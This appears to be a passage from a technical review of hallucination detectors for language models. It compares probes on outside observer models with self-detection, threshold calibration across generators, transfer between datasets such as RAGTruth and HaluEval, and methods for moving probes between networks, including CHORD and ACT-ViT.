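The training and test data in this comparison shared inputs, because all six models answered the same ones. A probe that wasn't trained on GPT-4's summary of an article might still have been trained on the other five models' labeled summaries of it, and could have learned which articles tend to cause errors. In a stricter version, the researchers split the data by document so that no test input appeared in training. The change in that version was −0.003 on average, and between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual generators.

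Another possible problem is that, with the training size fixed, including one generator's answers means training on fewer answers from the other five. In a control that kept the generator in and changed only this balance, the effect was +0.001, too small to matter.

Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that testing on an unseen generator lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02, though they note that they haven't shown the drop to be zero. That seems right for a generator similar to these six but less certain for one unlike them. When they left out Llama-2-13B, the 7B and 70B versions stayed in the training data, and when they left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 stayed. Only Mistral-7B had no close relative among the other five. Leaving out all three Llama 2 models at once would be a harder test and would need no new labels.

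Testing on a newer generator would be better still, and at least one is available. *LUMINA* (2025), which describes another detector, used an extended RAGTruth test set that includes annotated answers by Llama 3 8B.

The experiment also doesn't show what the probe loses by using an outside model, since it includes no probe on a generator's own hidden states. Although the generator can change, the probe depends strongly on the observer. When the researchers accidentally ran an observer at a different numerical precision from the one they had used in fitting, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16, at least as much as the drop they estimate for a new generator.

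### Why the threshold doesn't carry over

A user has to pick a score above which the detector flags an answer. The precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are really flawed, depends on how often the generator makes errors:

precision = r·e / (r·e + f·(1 − e))

Here r is the recall, f is the false positive rate and e is the share of flawed answers. Suppose the detector catches 70 percent of flawed answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of correct ones, whichever model wrote them. Mistral gave 251 flawed answers out of 450 in the test, so the detector flags 176 of those and 20 correct ones, and its precision is about 90 percent. GPT-4 gave only 42 flawed answers out of 450, so the detector flags 29 of those and 41 correct ones, and its precision is about 42 percent.

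The detector is the same in both cases, and its AUROC could be identical. But someone who tested it on Mistral's output and then used it on GPT-4's would find that most of its alarms were now false.

The published results are worse than this example, in which the detector would still have an F1 of 0.52 on GPT-4. At a threshold of 0.5, the 14B probe had an F1 of 0.763 over all test answers but only about 0.40 on the two OpenAI models. If the 14B probe caught 70 percent of GPT-4's flawed answers, an F1 of 0.40 would mean a precision of about 28 percent. The combined detector did better on these two generators, with an F1 between 0.56 and 0.58, but this was still far below its pooled 0.820.

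Part of the problem has a standard correction. Rathmayr and colleagues weighted the training data so that flawed and correct answers counted equally, so a score of 0.5 should mean "as likely flawed as not" only for a generator that errs half the time. For another error rate e and a score p, the corrected odds are:

odds of a flaw = p/(1 − p) × e/(1 − e)

For GPT-4, e/(1 − e) is 0.093/0.907, or about 0.10. An answer with a score of 0.5 therefore has a 9 percent chance of being flawed, and that chance reaches 50 percent at a score of 0.91. For Mistral, it reaches 50 percent at a score of 0.44.

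The correction assumes that flawed answers get similar scores whichever model wrote them, and that correct answers do too. This is only roughly true here, given that the AUROC is lower for the OpenAI models. The correction also requires an estimate of e, so someone would have to check a sample of the new generator's answers by hand. With 200 answers, the estimate for a model like GPT-4 would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. Checking that sample is far less work than labelling a training set, but even a detector that ranks a new model's answers well needs some labels before anyone can use it on them.

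### From RAGTruth to HaluEval

Rathmayr and colleagues also ran their probes, without refitting, on the *HaluEval* benchmark (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), where the errors have a different origin. Li and colleagues took questions, conversations and news articles that already had a correct response, and had ChatGPT write a false counterpart for each. For a question about the political party of the man who opened a certain building, the correct answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party". The benchmark has 10,000 examples of each type.

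| Task | AUROC on HaluEval, four observers |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.837 to 0.943 |
| Dialogue | 0.682 to 0.804 |
| Summarization | 0.643 to 0.704 |

For three of the four observers, the question-answering result is higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. Detectors normally do worse on a new dataset, so this gain suggests that HaluEval's false answers are easy to spot. Singh and Paudel's classifiers, whose training data included HaluEval examples, got AUROCs of at least 0.997 on it, even with a half-billion-parameter observer.

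Length may be part of the reason. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, both in HaluEval and in its main datasets. Li and colleagues let ChatGPT make the false answer about five words longer than the correct one, which is a large difference when the correct answer is a single word. On RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone gives an AUROC of 0.712 for answers to questions but only 0.515 for summaries. A probe that had learned to associate length with hallucination would therefore transfer well to HaluEval's questions and badly to its summaries, as in the table.

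When the researchers compared only RAGTruth answers of similar length, the 14B probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, which is some evidence that the probe mostly uses something other than length. They don't report the same check for HaluEval, where it would be more useful.

The most worrying result is on summarization, where the probes lost 0.10 to 0.17 AUROC. The loss on dialogue could be because RAGTruth contains no dialogue, but it does contain summaries, and both it and HaluEval take news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail collection. Since the task and much of the subject matter are the same, the most likely cause is how the errors were produced. The models in RAGTruth made their errors by accident, while ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's on purpose and then selected the most plausible ones. CH-Wang and colleagues saw a similar drop between a model's own errors and errors written by people.

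Dubanowska and colleagues found much worse transfer with a simpler design. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B's hidden states for its own RAGTruth answers, and the probes had an AUROC of 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on six times as many generators and used a probe that overfits less, so theirs might do better on SQuAD. Alternatively, hallucinations may simply be easier to detect on HaluEval's questions. Testing the Grounding Probe on SQuAD would help to settle this.

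The type of training label matters as well. The researchers trained other probes on 100,000 or more question-answering examples, labeled for whether the answer was correct, with no source document in the input. These probes got only 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, despite having many times more training data than the Grounding Probe. They differed from it in other ways, such as having no reduction to 512 numbers, but a gap of at least 0.08 remained when that difference was removed. This fits the distinction between wrong and unsupported text, since learning to recognize factually wrong answers is little help in checking answers against a document.

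### An earlier observer probe

Earlier work has probed a separate model that did not write the answer, although Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of none. They don't cite the closest example, *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, July 2025), which trained a linear probe on the hidden states of a frozen observer that reads a source text and a continuation. CH-Wang and colleagues fitted probes in 2023 on models that did not write the text, as a side experiment. Singh and Paudel's detector came out five months before the Grounding Probe. Gupta and Buscaldi published their span-level version in the same month.

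O'Neill and colleagues use the hidden state at the full stop of the last sentence, so their probe judges one sentence at a time, which is closer to judging a span than judging a whole answer is. They took news articles and summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum (BBC articles with one-sentence summaries) and had a version of GPT-4.1 replace a sentence of each summary with either a supported or an unsupported one. The same model wrote both kinds, so the probe couldn't succeed by telling human text from machine text. With cross-validation on each dataset, the probe's F1 was 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.97 on XSum.

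The transfer tests used Gemma-2-9B as the observer, with training on one news collection and testing on the other. The probe's performance dropped very little, but a detector based on word overlap between the summary and the article fell from an F1 of 0.78 to 0.42 when moved from CNN/Daily Mail to XSum.

This is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on which newspaper the article comes from. But both collections are news, and the same model wrote the errors in both, following the same instructions. The Grounding Probe did badly when it moved to HaluEval's summaries, where the errors had a different origin. O'Neill and colleagues warn that artificial errors may have patterns that make them easier to detect.

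They also built a harder dataset, ContraTales, of short stories whose last sentence may contradict the first. In one story, a man who has been bald for ten years goes to the barber for a haircut. The last sentence contains no invented name or number, so detecting the error depends on recognizing that a bald man doesn't need a haircut. The probe's F1 on ContraTales was 0.75 with Gemma-2-9B, even though the probe was trained on other stories of the same kind.

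Another of their experiments suggests that the probe may partly measure whether text repeats what came before. They ran it on a million passages of ordinary text, and the passages with the lowest hallucination scores consistently repeated themselves. When they added the probe's weight vector to Gemma-2-2B's hidden states as it wrote summaries, the share of summaries with hallucinations rose to 86 percent. When they subtracted it, the share was 35 percent, but 84 percent of the summaries became repetitive. In a summary, repetition is a good sign of support because a supported sentence mostly restates the article, but it would be a poor way to detect a contradiction made from the article's own words.

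O'Neill and colleagues call their detector "generator-agnostic", which is accurate in that it needs only the finished text. But each of their datasets contains errors by a single model, so they never measured how the score changes from one generator to another. Rathmayr and colleagues, who were not the first to probe an observer, measured that change on errors that models made naturally, using a breakdown by generator and hold-out controls.

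## Small models judging larger ones, and a model judging itself

The results of Rathmayr and colleagues leave open whether an outside model misses something that self-detection would catch.

Any advantage a model has in detecting its own errors has to come from its weights. A hidden state depends only on the weights and the tokens so far, so running the prompt and the finished text through the generator again reproduces the hidden states it had while writing, apart from rounding. If the network that made an error had only a weak association between a person and a birth year, its hidden states may reflect this, while another network may have learned the year well or not at all.

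### Finding the first wrong token

Gupta and Buscaldi compared the two at the span level, using the token labels "begin", "inside" and "outside". In "born in Ramos Mejia", where the birthplace is wrong, "Ramos" gets the tag "begin", "Mejia" gets "inside", and "born" and "in" get "outside".

These starting tokens, or onsets, can be rare. In Mistral-7B's test answers from the question-answering part of RAGTruth, 57 of 11,914 tokens (0.48 percent) are onsets. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens has 50 onsets, and a detector catches 25 of them while flagging 1 percent of the other tokens. It raises about 100 false alarms, so its precision is 20 percent. If it flagged 2 percent of the other tokens, its precision would fall to 11 percent, but its AUROC would hardly change.

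The area under the precision-recall curve does reflect this difference. It is the average of the precision values at each real onset when all tokens are ranked by score. If a text has three onsets, at ranks 1, 4 and 10, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, which average 0.60. A random ranking scores about the share of tokens that are onsets, which is 0.005 on Mistral's text.

Gupta and Buscaldi choose the ten modules of the observer whose activations differ most on average between correct and hallucinated tokens. They join each token's activations from these modules into one vector and train five classifiers on the vectors. The simplest is a small neural network that classifies each token separately. Another is a BiLSTM, a network that processes the token sequence in both directions. The other three end in a conditional random field (CRF), which scores whole sequences of tags and so avoids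 impossible ones, such as "inside" directly after "outside".

In their most interesting test, the observer was SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) and the generator was the much larger Mistral-7B. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for onsets.

| Classifier | Mistral 7B on its own text | SmolLM2 1.7B on Mistral's text |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| BiLSTM | 0.205 | 0.193 |
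| BiLSTM with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| BiLSTM with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| Random ranking | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The small observer's best result, 0.242, is slightly above Mistral's own best of 0.221. Gupta and Buscaldi point out that the comparison covers one pair of models, one dataset and one random seed, with only 57 onsets, and that self-detection does better with the two simpler classifiers. If we treat the area as a proportion measured on 57 onsets, its standard error is about 0.055, more than twice the gap between the two results. Some of that error cancels because both detectors were tested on the same text, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

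The training also differed in a way that might favour the observer. In all the cross-model runs, but not when Mistral judged itself, the tag scores were multiplied by class weights before the CRF chose a sequence, which favours the rare "begin" tag. This difference affects only the classifiers with a CRF, and the observer is ahead only under those classifiers. Gupta and Buscaldi also ran Mistral at 8-bit precision and the other models at 16-bit.

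A detector using Mistral's hidden states might also be able to score higher than 0.221. On SmolLM2's own text, a random set of ten modules raised the token-by-token classifier's area from 0.330 to 0.380, so the rule for choosing modules is probably not the best one. I would read the table as a tie, which means that a model a quarter of Mistral's size wasn't clearly worse at finding Mistral's errors.

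The advantage of an outside observer is clearer on SmolLM2's answers, which have 265 onsets in the test set. The precision-recall area was 0.362 with SmolLM2's own hidden states and 0.471 with Gemma 2 2B's. A competing detector by Ogasa and Arase, which uses attention patterns, also improved with Gemma 2 as the observer, from 0.371 to 0.407. But Gemma 2 is more capable than SmolLM2, which may explain these gains.

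Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability. Qwen 1.5B is slightly smaller than SmolLM2, but its best F1 on SmolLM2's onsets was 0.41, compared with 0.35 for SmolLM2's self-detection.

### Size when the answers come from memory

An observer can check a RAGTruth answer against the supplied passage, but trivia answers come without one. Mrykhin and Malykh tested detectors on trivia at the answer level, building them on three Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 12B.

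The Prompt Embedding Probe usually places its extra vectors before the text. The text's tokens can attend to these vectors, which changes their hidden states. A linear probe then scores the hidden state of one token near the end of the answer. Training runs the whole network at every step. It took about 85 minutes on one GPU for the 8B model, far longer than fitting a linear probe to stored hidden states.

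| Detector, on its own model's trivia answers | Linear probe | Prompt Embedding Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.766 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.762 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.755 | 0.868 |

The added vectors helped the larger models most, so the benefit of size seems to depend on whether the detector can adapt the hidden states to the task.

In the cross-model test, each detector generally did best on its own model's answers. That sounds like evidence for self-detection but isn't. Take these invented AUROCs:

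| | Small model's answers | Large model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on the small model | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Detector on the large model | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Each detector does best on its own model's text. But the large model's detector is the better choice for checking the small model's answers, because it scores 0.83 on them and the small model's own detector scores 0.79. Evaluating self-detection therefore requires comparing detectors on the same answers, and in the real experiment the largest model usually did best in that comparison.

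This test is also harder for an outside observer than Gupta and Buscaldi's. They trained their observers on labelled text from the generator to be judged, whereas Mrykhin and Malykh's observers were trained only on their own model's answers. Gemma 3 12B was used without any tuning of its own, so the comparison across families may understate how well Gemma can do.

A small model can judge a larger model's answers well with enough training. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether eight models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, were correct. On Llama3-70B's answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.849. Llama3-70B's own estimate, the probability it gave to "yes" when asked if its answer was correct, reached only 0.584, but Llama had no training for this task. A fairer comparison used answers by Qwen3-32B,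 which were not in the training data. The fine-tuned 8B model scored 0.877 on them, and a version trained only on Qwen3-32B's answers scored 0.876.

### Detectors trained on invented errors

One finding seems to favour a detector built for each model. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model makes even though it has the right answer. They asked Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each question six times and kept the questions that a model got right every time. Then they added a harmless instruction to the prompt, and the models got 4 to 14 percent of these questions wrong. Llama, for instance, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

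In a footnote, Simhi and colleagues report that a probe was worse at detecting a model's hallucinations when its training data wasn't specific to that model. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind. The general-purpose training set paired each question with its correct answer and a plausible wrong answer that Mistral was asked to write. Classifiers trained on this set were always worse at finding a model's real errors than classifiers trained on that model's own errors.

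This doesn't conflict with the success of outside observers, because the hidden states came from the generator in both cases and only the training text changed. Mistral wrote the invented answers itself, so the problem is probably that they were wrong on purpose. The Grounding Probe lost accuracy on HaluEval's deliberately false summaries, possibly for the same reason. Anyone reusing invented errors to save on labelling should therefore be careful, whichever model the detector is built on.

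The same work does show that models often fail on different questions. Simhi and colleagues took the questions that two models could both answer and divided the number both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. This ratio was only 0.09 to 0.16. If each model erred independently on 5 to 12 percent of the questions, we would expect about 0.03 to 0.06, so there is some overlap beyond chance, but not much.

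### Three explanations of outside detection

An outside model might catch errors because it knows the facts, because the wording gives the errors away, or because the same questions are hard for every model. These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The observer knows the facts | It misses errors about facts it hasn't learned | Split the errors by whether the observer can answer the question itself |
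| The wording gives errors away | A small model or a text-only classifier does nearly as well, even on facts it hasn't learned | Change only the date or name and keep the rest of the sentence |
| The same questions are hard for all models | The question alone predicts the error | Remove the answer, or compare right and wrong answers to the same question |

There is good evidence that a judge's knowledge matters. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge answers by both models, and Qwen judged both sets of answers better than Llama did. Qwen is also the stronger model on this exam, answering 83.5 percent of questions correctly against Llama's 78.3 percent.

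When Xiao and colleagues removed the answers and asked only whether a model would get the question right, Qwen's advantage disappeared. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that Llama has no private information about its own correctness. I think these two numbers are weak evidence for that, because Llama answers about 78 percent of the questions correctly, and predicting "correct" every time would be about as accurate.

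They also tried to measure the effect of wording by training Qwen3-8B on the question alone, the question with the chosen answer letter, or the question with the full response. Each addition raised accuracy. For the version trained on eight models, the letter added about 7 percentage points, which fits the model comparing the answer with what it has learned. They attribute the further gain from the full response to its phrasing. But these responses average 198 tokens and often contain reasoning, so an observer could check the reasoning as well as notice a hesitant tone. Replacing one date in an otherwise identical sentence would be a cleaner test of wording.

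For span-level detection, wording could also include the type of word where errors tend to start. A detector that flagged the first token of every name and number would find many error onsets without any information about which names and numbers are wrong. Comparing the observers with this rule would show how much of their precision-recall area comes from flagging such words.

Shared difficulty can explain part of the answer-level results. Mrykhin and Malykh ran their detectors on the question before the model had written an answer. In eight of nine model-dataset combinations, these detectors still beat a linear probe that used the answer. A detector can therefore do quite well without using the error itself, but that would not help it find a wrong date in a paragraph.

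### Looking for private information

Shared difficulty can also hide an advantage of self-detection. If two models fail on mostly the same questions, an observer can use its own errors to predict the generator's. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with linear probes that predict whether a particular model will answer a question correctly. The probes use the hidden state of the question's last token, taken from either that model or another. The models see only the question, so no observer can check the answer against its own knowledge.

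On all the questions together, self-detection had little or no advantage. In the version that included Qwen3-32B, which took its factual questions from three datasets, Gemma-2-9B's own probe beat the best outside probe by about 0.02 AUROC. The other three models' own probes ranged from 0.002 ahead to 0.014 behind. Gemma's lead may not come from private information, since its hidden states were also usually the best for predicting the other models' errors.

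The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions, so Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, self-detection did better for factual questions. Its lead on TriviaQA was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers, and reached 0.081 for Gemma at the best layer. Self-detection had no such lead in mathematics, where outside probes were often better.

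The lead on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that the lead comes from how each model recalls facts. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on the problem itself, which any model can read.

The disagreement test exaggerates how much private information matters in practice, though. If an observer's hidden states perfectly predicted the observer's own success, that signal would be right about the generator on 80 percent of all questions but always wrong on the questions where the two models disagree. The test is a good way to find out whether private information exists, but someone checking a model's output has to deal with all the questions, and across all of them the choice of observer mattered at least as much as the small private signal.

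Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour also have mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage when a model predicted itself.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a different method and found the opposite. It replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. However, an outside observer may gain the same information by reading the explanation, since it is ordinary text. Neither study is about detecting errors, so I wouldn't put much weight on them here.

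None of these studies tests for private information at the span level. One could sample several answers to the same question from one generator and find cases where one answer gives the right date and another gives a wrong one. Putting both dates into the same sentence would hold the question's difficulty and the wording fixed. If a probe on the generator still separated the two dates better than a probe on an outside model that can recall the right date, that would be fairly strong evidence of private information at the span level.

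## Moving a trained probe into another network

In nearly all the comparisons so far, the probe was tested on the same network whose hidden states it was trained on, and only the text changed. Moving its weights to another network is the strictest form of transfer, and there is a simple reason to expect it to fail. All the results in this section are answer-level.

### Why the weights don't fit

The swap in the earlier toy example could happen in real networks. If the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices are swapped along with the entries, the network's output stays exactly the same. Training starts from random weights and ends in one of many such arrangements, so entry 17 in one network is unrelated to entry 17 in another.

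A rotation is a slightly more general version of the same problem. The toy probe from earlier has w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0. If a wrong token in network A has the hidden state (2, −1) and a right token has (0, −3), the sums are 1.5 and −1.5, so the probabilities of an error are 0.82 and 0.18.

Suppose network B holds the same information, but rotated by a quarter turn R, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). The wrong token is now at (1, 2) and the right one at (3, 0). The old weights give them scores of 2 and 3, so the right token looks more suspicious than the wrong one. Rotating the weights by R gives Rw = (−0.5, 1), which restores the original scores.

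| Network and weights | Wrong token | Right token |
|---|---|---|
| A with w | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| B with w | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| B with Rw | 0.82 | 0.18 |

This works for any rotation and any number of dimensions, because turning two vectors together doesn't change their dot product: (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h.

In 4,096 dimensions, the old weights are very unlikely to do reasonably well by luck, because two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Suppose the hidden states scatter equally in every direction and the probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on its own network. On a randomly rotated copy, it would keep about 1.6 percent of the separation between right and wrong answers, and its AUROC would be about 0.51. Real hidden states scatter much more in some directions than in others, so real results can be further above or below 0.5.

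Networks differ in width, and they may also hold the useful signal in different places. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate probe at every layer for six token positions in the answer. For questions about film roles, the best probe in Mistral-7B was at the first token and layer 14. New probes fitted at the same token and layer in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored about 0.07 below those networks' best probes.

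### Three probes on three networks

Deng and colleagues tested the strict form in a pilot study. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, whose hidden states have the same width, so they didn't have to pad or cut them. The data mixed seven benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, code and calls to software tools, with up to 1,000 examples from each. They trained on 20 percent of the examples and tested on the rest.

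Three kinds of detector all had a strong AUROC on the network they were trained on, but fell close to 0.5 on the other two networks. The first, a mass-mean probe, has weights equal to the average hidden state of truthful answers minus the average hidden state of hallucinated ones. The second predicts how much a model's answers would vary in meaning if it answered the question several times. The third is a small neural classifier that takes the hidden state of the answer's last token as input.

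In the main experiment, the researchers trained detectors on two of three model families and tested them on the third, using eight models in all. Four detectors, one of which uses attention patterns, averaged between 0.498 and 0.518 on the unseen family. The researchers had widened the narrower hidden states to a common width by inserting zeros, which lets a probe's weights be multiplied with them but doesn't make the entries correspond across models.

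When Deng and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the benchmark instead, the same methods scored 0.637 to 0.680, which is mediocre but well above chance. This helps rule out the possibility that the detectors are simply bad. They point out that the training sets also differed, so the comparison supports the coordinate explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Comparing hidden states with each other

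CHORD, the detector Deng and colleagues propose, relies on the idea that relations between hidden states are more stable than the states themselves. The toy example shows why this is reasonable. The two hidden states are (2, −1) and (0, −3) in network A, and (1, 2) and (3, 0) in network B. Both pairs are √8, or about 2.83, apart, so the rotation wouldn't affect a detector that used only such distances.

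CHORD processes an answer in these steps:

1. It takes the hidden states of three tokens near the end of the answer at three layers near the middle of the network, which makes nine vectors.
2. It stretches each vector to 8,192 entries by spreading zeros through it. For a network with 4,096 entries, every second position is zero.
3. It cuts each vector into 64 blocks of 128 entries. Each block is one node of a graph, so there are 576 nodes.
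4. For every pair of nodes, it records how far apart they are in layer, token and block position, along with the similarity and distance of their contents.
5. An attention network passes information between the nodes, using these pair records, and then combines the nodes into one vector, from which a small classifier computes the probability that the answer is truthful.

Training also imitates the final test. Each step sets aside one training network and learns an extra penalty that improves the detector's results on that network. The penalty is meant to steer the detector towards signals that several networks share.

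CHORD needs no labels from the target network and no examples from its family. It needs the target's hidden states when it scores an answer, so it can't be used on a model available only through an API. Choosing a threshold would still take a few labels, as with the Grounding Probe.

CHORD's AUROC averaged 0.804 over eight target models and seven benchmarks. The best competitor, InterrogateLLM, averaged 0.715. It needs no training and works by asking a model to reconstruct the question from the answer, then comparing the result with the original question. CHORD was ahead in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark, although its lead was small on programming tasks (0.734 against 0.694).

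Model size had a modest effect. Among the Llama models, the AUROC rose from 0.794 on the 3B model to 0.830 on the 70B model, but the three Qwen models all scored between 0.803 and 0.809. When Deng and colleagues trained on small, medium or large models and tested on another size group, the AUROC ranged from 0.766 to 0.785 and was highest for large-to-small transfer. The size groups contain different model families, so these differences may not be due to size.

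### Does the graph really avoid coordinates?

The CHORD paper first tests simpler features, computed with fixed formulas, by training a classifier on one network and applying it directly to another. Features based on distances between tokens reached an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.67, and features that combined tokens, layers and blocks reached 0.69 to 0.73. Averages of the raw hidden states stayed at chance.

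However, the token-based feature is a weighted average of hidden states, and the distances between tokens determine only the weights. If network B were a rotated copy of network A, the weights would be the same but the average would be rotated. A classifier trained on A's averages should then fail on B's, just as it does with raw states.

Something other than the coordinate-free distances must therefore be helping. The networks may have more in common than the rotation argument assumes, or the weighting may bring out a property that survives rotation, such as the vector's length. Full CHORD is similarly ambiguous because it receives similarities and distances as numbers but also the contents of each block, and a rotation would mix entries from different blocks.

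The ablations support the same conclusion. Without the attention mechanism that uses the pair records, the part most closely tied to relations, the average AUROC was 0.708. This is still 0.19 above the best ordinary probe, so about two thirds of the improvement remained. Without the special training procedure, the average AUROC was 0.727.

One could distinguish between these explanations by applying a random rotation to a network's hidden states and running the trained detector on them again. The rotation would preserve the information in the hidden states, and the experiment would need no new labels. If CHORD depends on relations, its score should barely change.

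The labels allow another shortcut. GPT-4o judged the answers, and an answer such as "I don't know" counted as truthful. Refusals are probably easy to recognise in any network, so a detector could raise its AUROC somewhat by recognising them, without detecting any false statements. Reporting the scores without refusals would show how much this matters.

The comparison also omits two simple alternatives that, like CHORD, need no target labels. One is to run the target's answers through the network the probe was trained on. The other is to run the other models' labelled answers through the target network and train a new probe on its activations. Obeso and colleagues tried both at the span level and lost only a few hundredths of AUROC. It isn't clear that CHORD would beat either one.

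### One detector with an adapter for each network

ACT-ViT, a detector by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, learns the correspondence between networks during training. It uses the hidden states of all layers and all answer tokens, which they call an activation tensor. It treats this tensor like an image, with layers and tokens as height and width, and hidden-state entries as colour channels.

A tensor covering 50 layers and 512 tokens, with 4,096 entries per hidden state, takes up about 0.2 gigabytes, so the detector first shrinks it. In most experiments it keeps the maximum of each entry over groups of neighbouring layers, which leaves 8 layers and up to 100 tokens. A linear adapter, a matrix specific to each network, then converts every hidden state to a common width. The rest of the detector, called the backbone, is the same for all networks. It is a vision transformer, a type of network that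 cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other.

The adapter corrects for the difference in coordinates. In the toy example, the adapter for network B would only have to turn (1, 2) back into (2, −1) for the backbone to receive the same vector as before. But the correction can't be exact, because the detector takes the maxima before the adapter acts. The entry-by-entry maximum of A's two states is (2, −1), which rotates to (1, 2), while the maximum of B's two states is (3, 2). In practice the adapter may learn to compensate for much of this mismatch.

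The researchers trained on Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five datasets: trivia, questions that require combining facts (with and without supporting text), film roles and the sentiment of film reviews. To test a new network, they trained on two of the three networks, froze the backbone, and trained a new adapter for the third on one dataset at a time. The result beat the best linear probe in 13 of 15 cases, by 0.021 AUROC on average.

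Comparing ACT-ViT with a linear probe doesn't show whether the other networks' data helped, because ACT-ViT is also a more powerful detector. The fairer comparison is with an ACT-ViT trained from scratch on the new network's data alone. The table gives averages over the five datasets.

| New network | Linear probe | ACT-ViT from scratch | Frozen backbone, new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.825 |
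| Llama-3-8B | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.859 | 0.890 | 0.894 |

The frozen backbone is only 0.003 better on average than training from scratch, and it is worse in 6 of the 15 cases, so most of the advantage over linear probes comes from the architecture. Still, with an adapter, a backbone works as well on a network it wasn't trained on as one trained for that network. This is decent evidence that the signal has a similar form in all three networks and that a linear map can align it.

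However, the adapter was trained on the new network's own labelled answers, using the full training set. In a test with few labels, Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that about 1,000 examples were enough to beat a linear probe trained on 10,000, but that test used a new dataset for a network that already had a trained adapter. Repeating it for a new network would show whether the method saves any labelling, which is the main reason to want this kind of transfer.

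How the data are split can matter as much as the differences in the table. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) tested ACT-ViT within single networks, splitting the data either by question or by answer. The AUROC was 0.02 to 0.06 higher with the split by answer, which can put the same question in both training and test data. Deng and colleagues avoided this overlap for CHORD by splitting the questions before any model answered them.

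### Fitting a map between two networks

A more direct remedy would be to learn the correspondence without any hallucination labels. Both networks process the same text, which can be any text, and this gives pairs of hidden states. A least-squares fit then finds the matrix T for which T·h_B comes closest to h_A. The old probe can score network B through this matrix:

w·(T·h_B) = (Tᵀw)·h_B

The moved weights are therefore Tᵀw, where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns exchanged. If B is an exact rotation of A, this equals Rw from the toy example. A and B can have different widths because T can be rectangular.

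For widths of 4,096 and 5,120, T has about 21 million entries, but there is no need to compute them all. With ordinary least squares, fitting a linear model on B's hidden states to predict the score of A's probe gives Tᵀw while estimating only 5,120 weights and a constant. Moving a probe this way is therefore the same as training a new probe to copy the old one, including its mistakes.

How well a copied probe would work depends on how similar the networks are after allowing for a rotation. Deng and colleagues measured this by finding each example's ten nearest neighbours in each network and counting the matches. If the networks processed the same text and differed only by a rotation, all the neighbours would match. For raw hidden states the overlap was only 3 to 11 percent, compared with 0.2 percent expected by chance. However, each model processed its own answers, so some of the disagreement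 comes from the text. Two networks could also be related by a general linear map and still have different neighbours, because such a map can stretch and squeeze the space.

Neither CHORD nor ACT-ViT tests such a map. Deng and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025) on how concepts transfer between language models, the closest related question. Among hallucination probes, the adapters in ACT-ViT come closest, but they learn from labels and don't have to reproduce another network's hidden states.

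A label-free map also has limited practical value, because anyone who still has the labelled text can fit a fresh probe on the new network. Rathmayr and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each observer, and each took 14 to 50 minutes on one GPU. A map would be useful mainly when someone has published a probe but not its training data, or when the data's licence forbids further use.

### Spans

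Neither CHORD nor ACT-ViT includes span-level results. Plain probes should also fail to transfer at the span level, because a span-level probe applies the same kind of weights to each token, and those weights are tied to the coordinates of the network it was trained on. The methods that did transfer are less certain to work on spans.

CHORD uses only three tokens from the end of the answer, and Deng and colleagues found that tokens from the beginning or middle worked less well. The signal at a wrong date in the second sentence of a long biography may be weaker than the signal at the end of a wrong answer. ACT-ViT keeps each token separate in its usual setting, so with some changes it could probably score each token, but it would need token labels for training.

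A smaller problem with using a learned map for spans is that networks split text into tokens differently, so "Mejia" might be two tokens in one network and three in another. The fit would have to use matching positions, such as the last token of each word.

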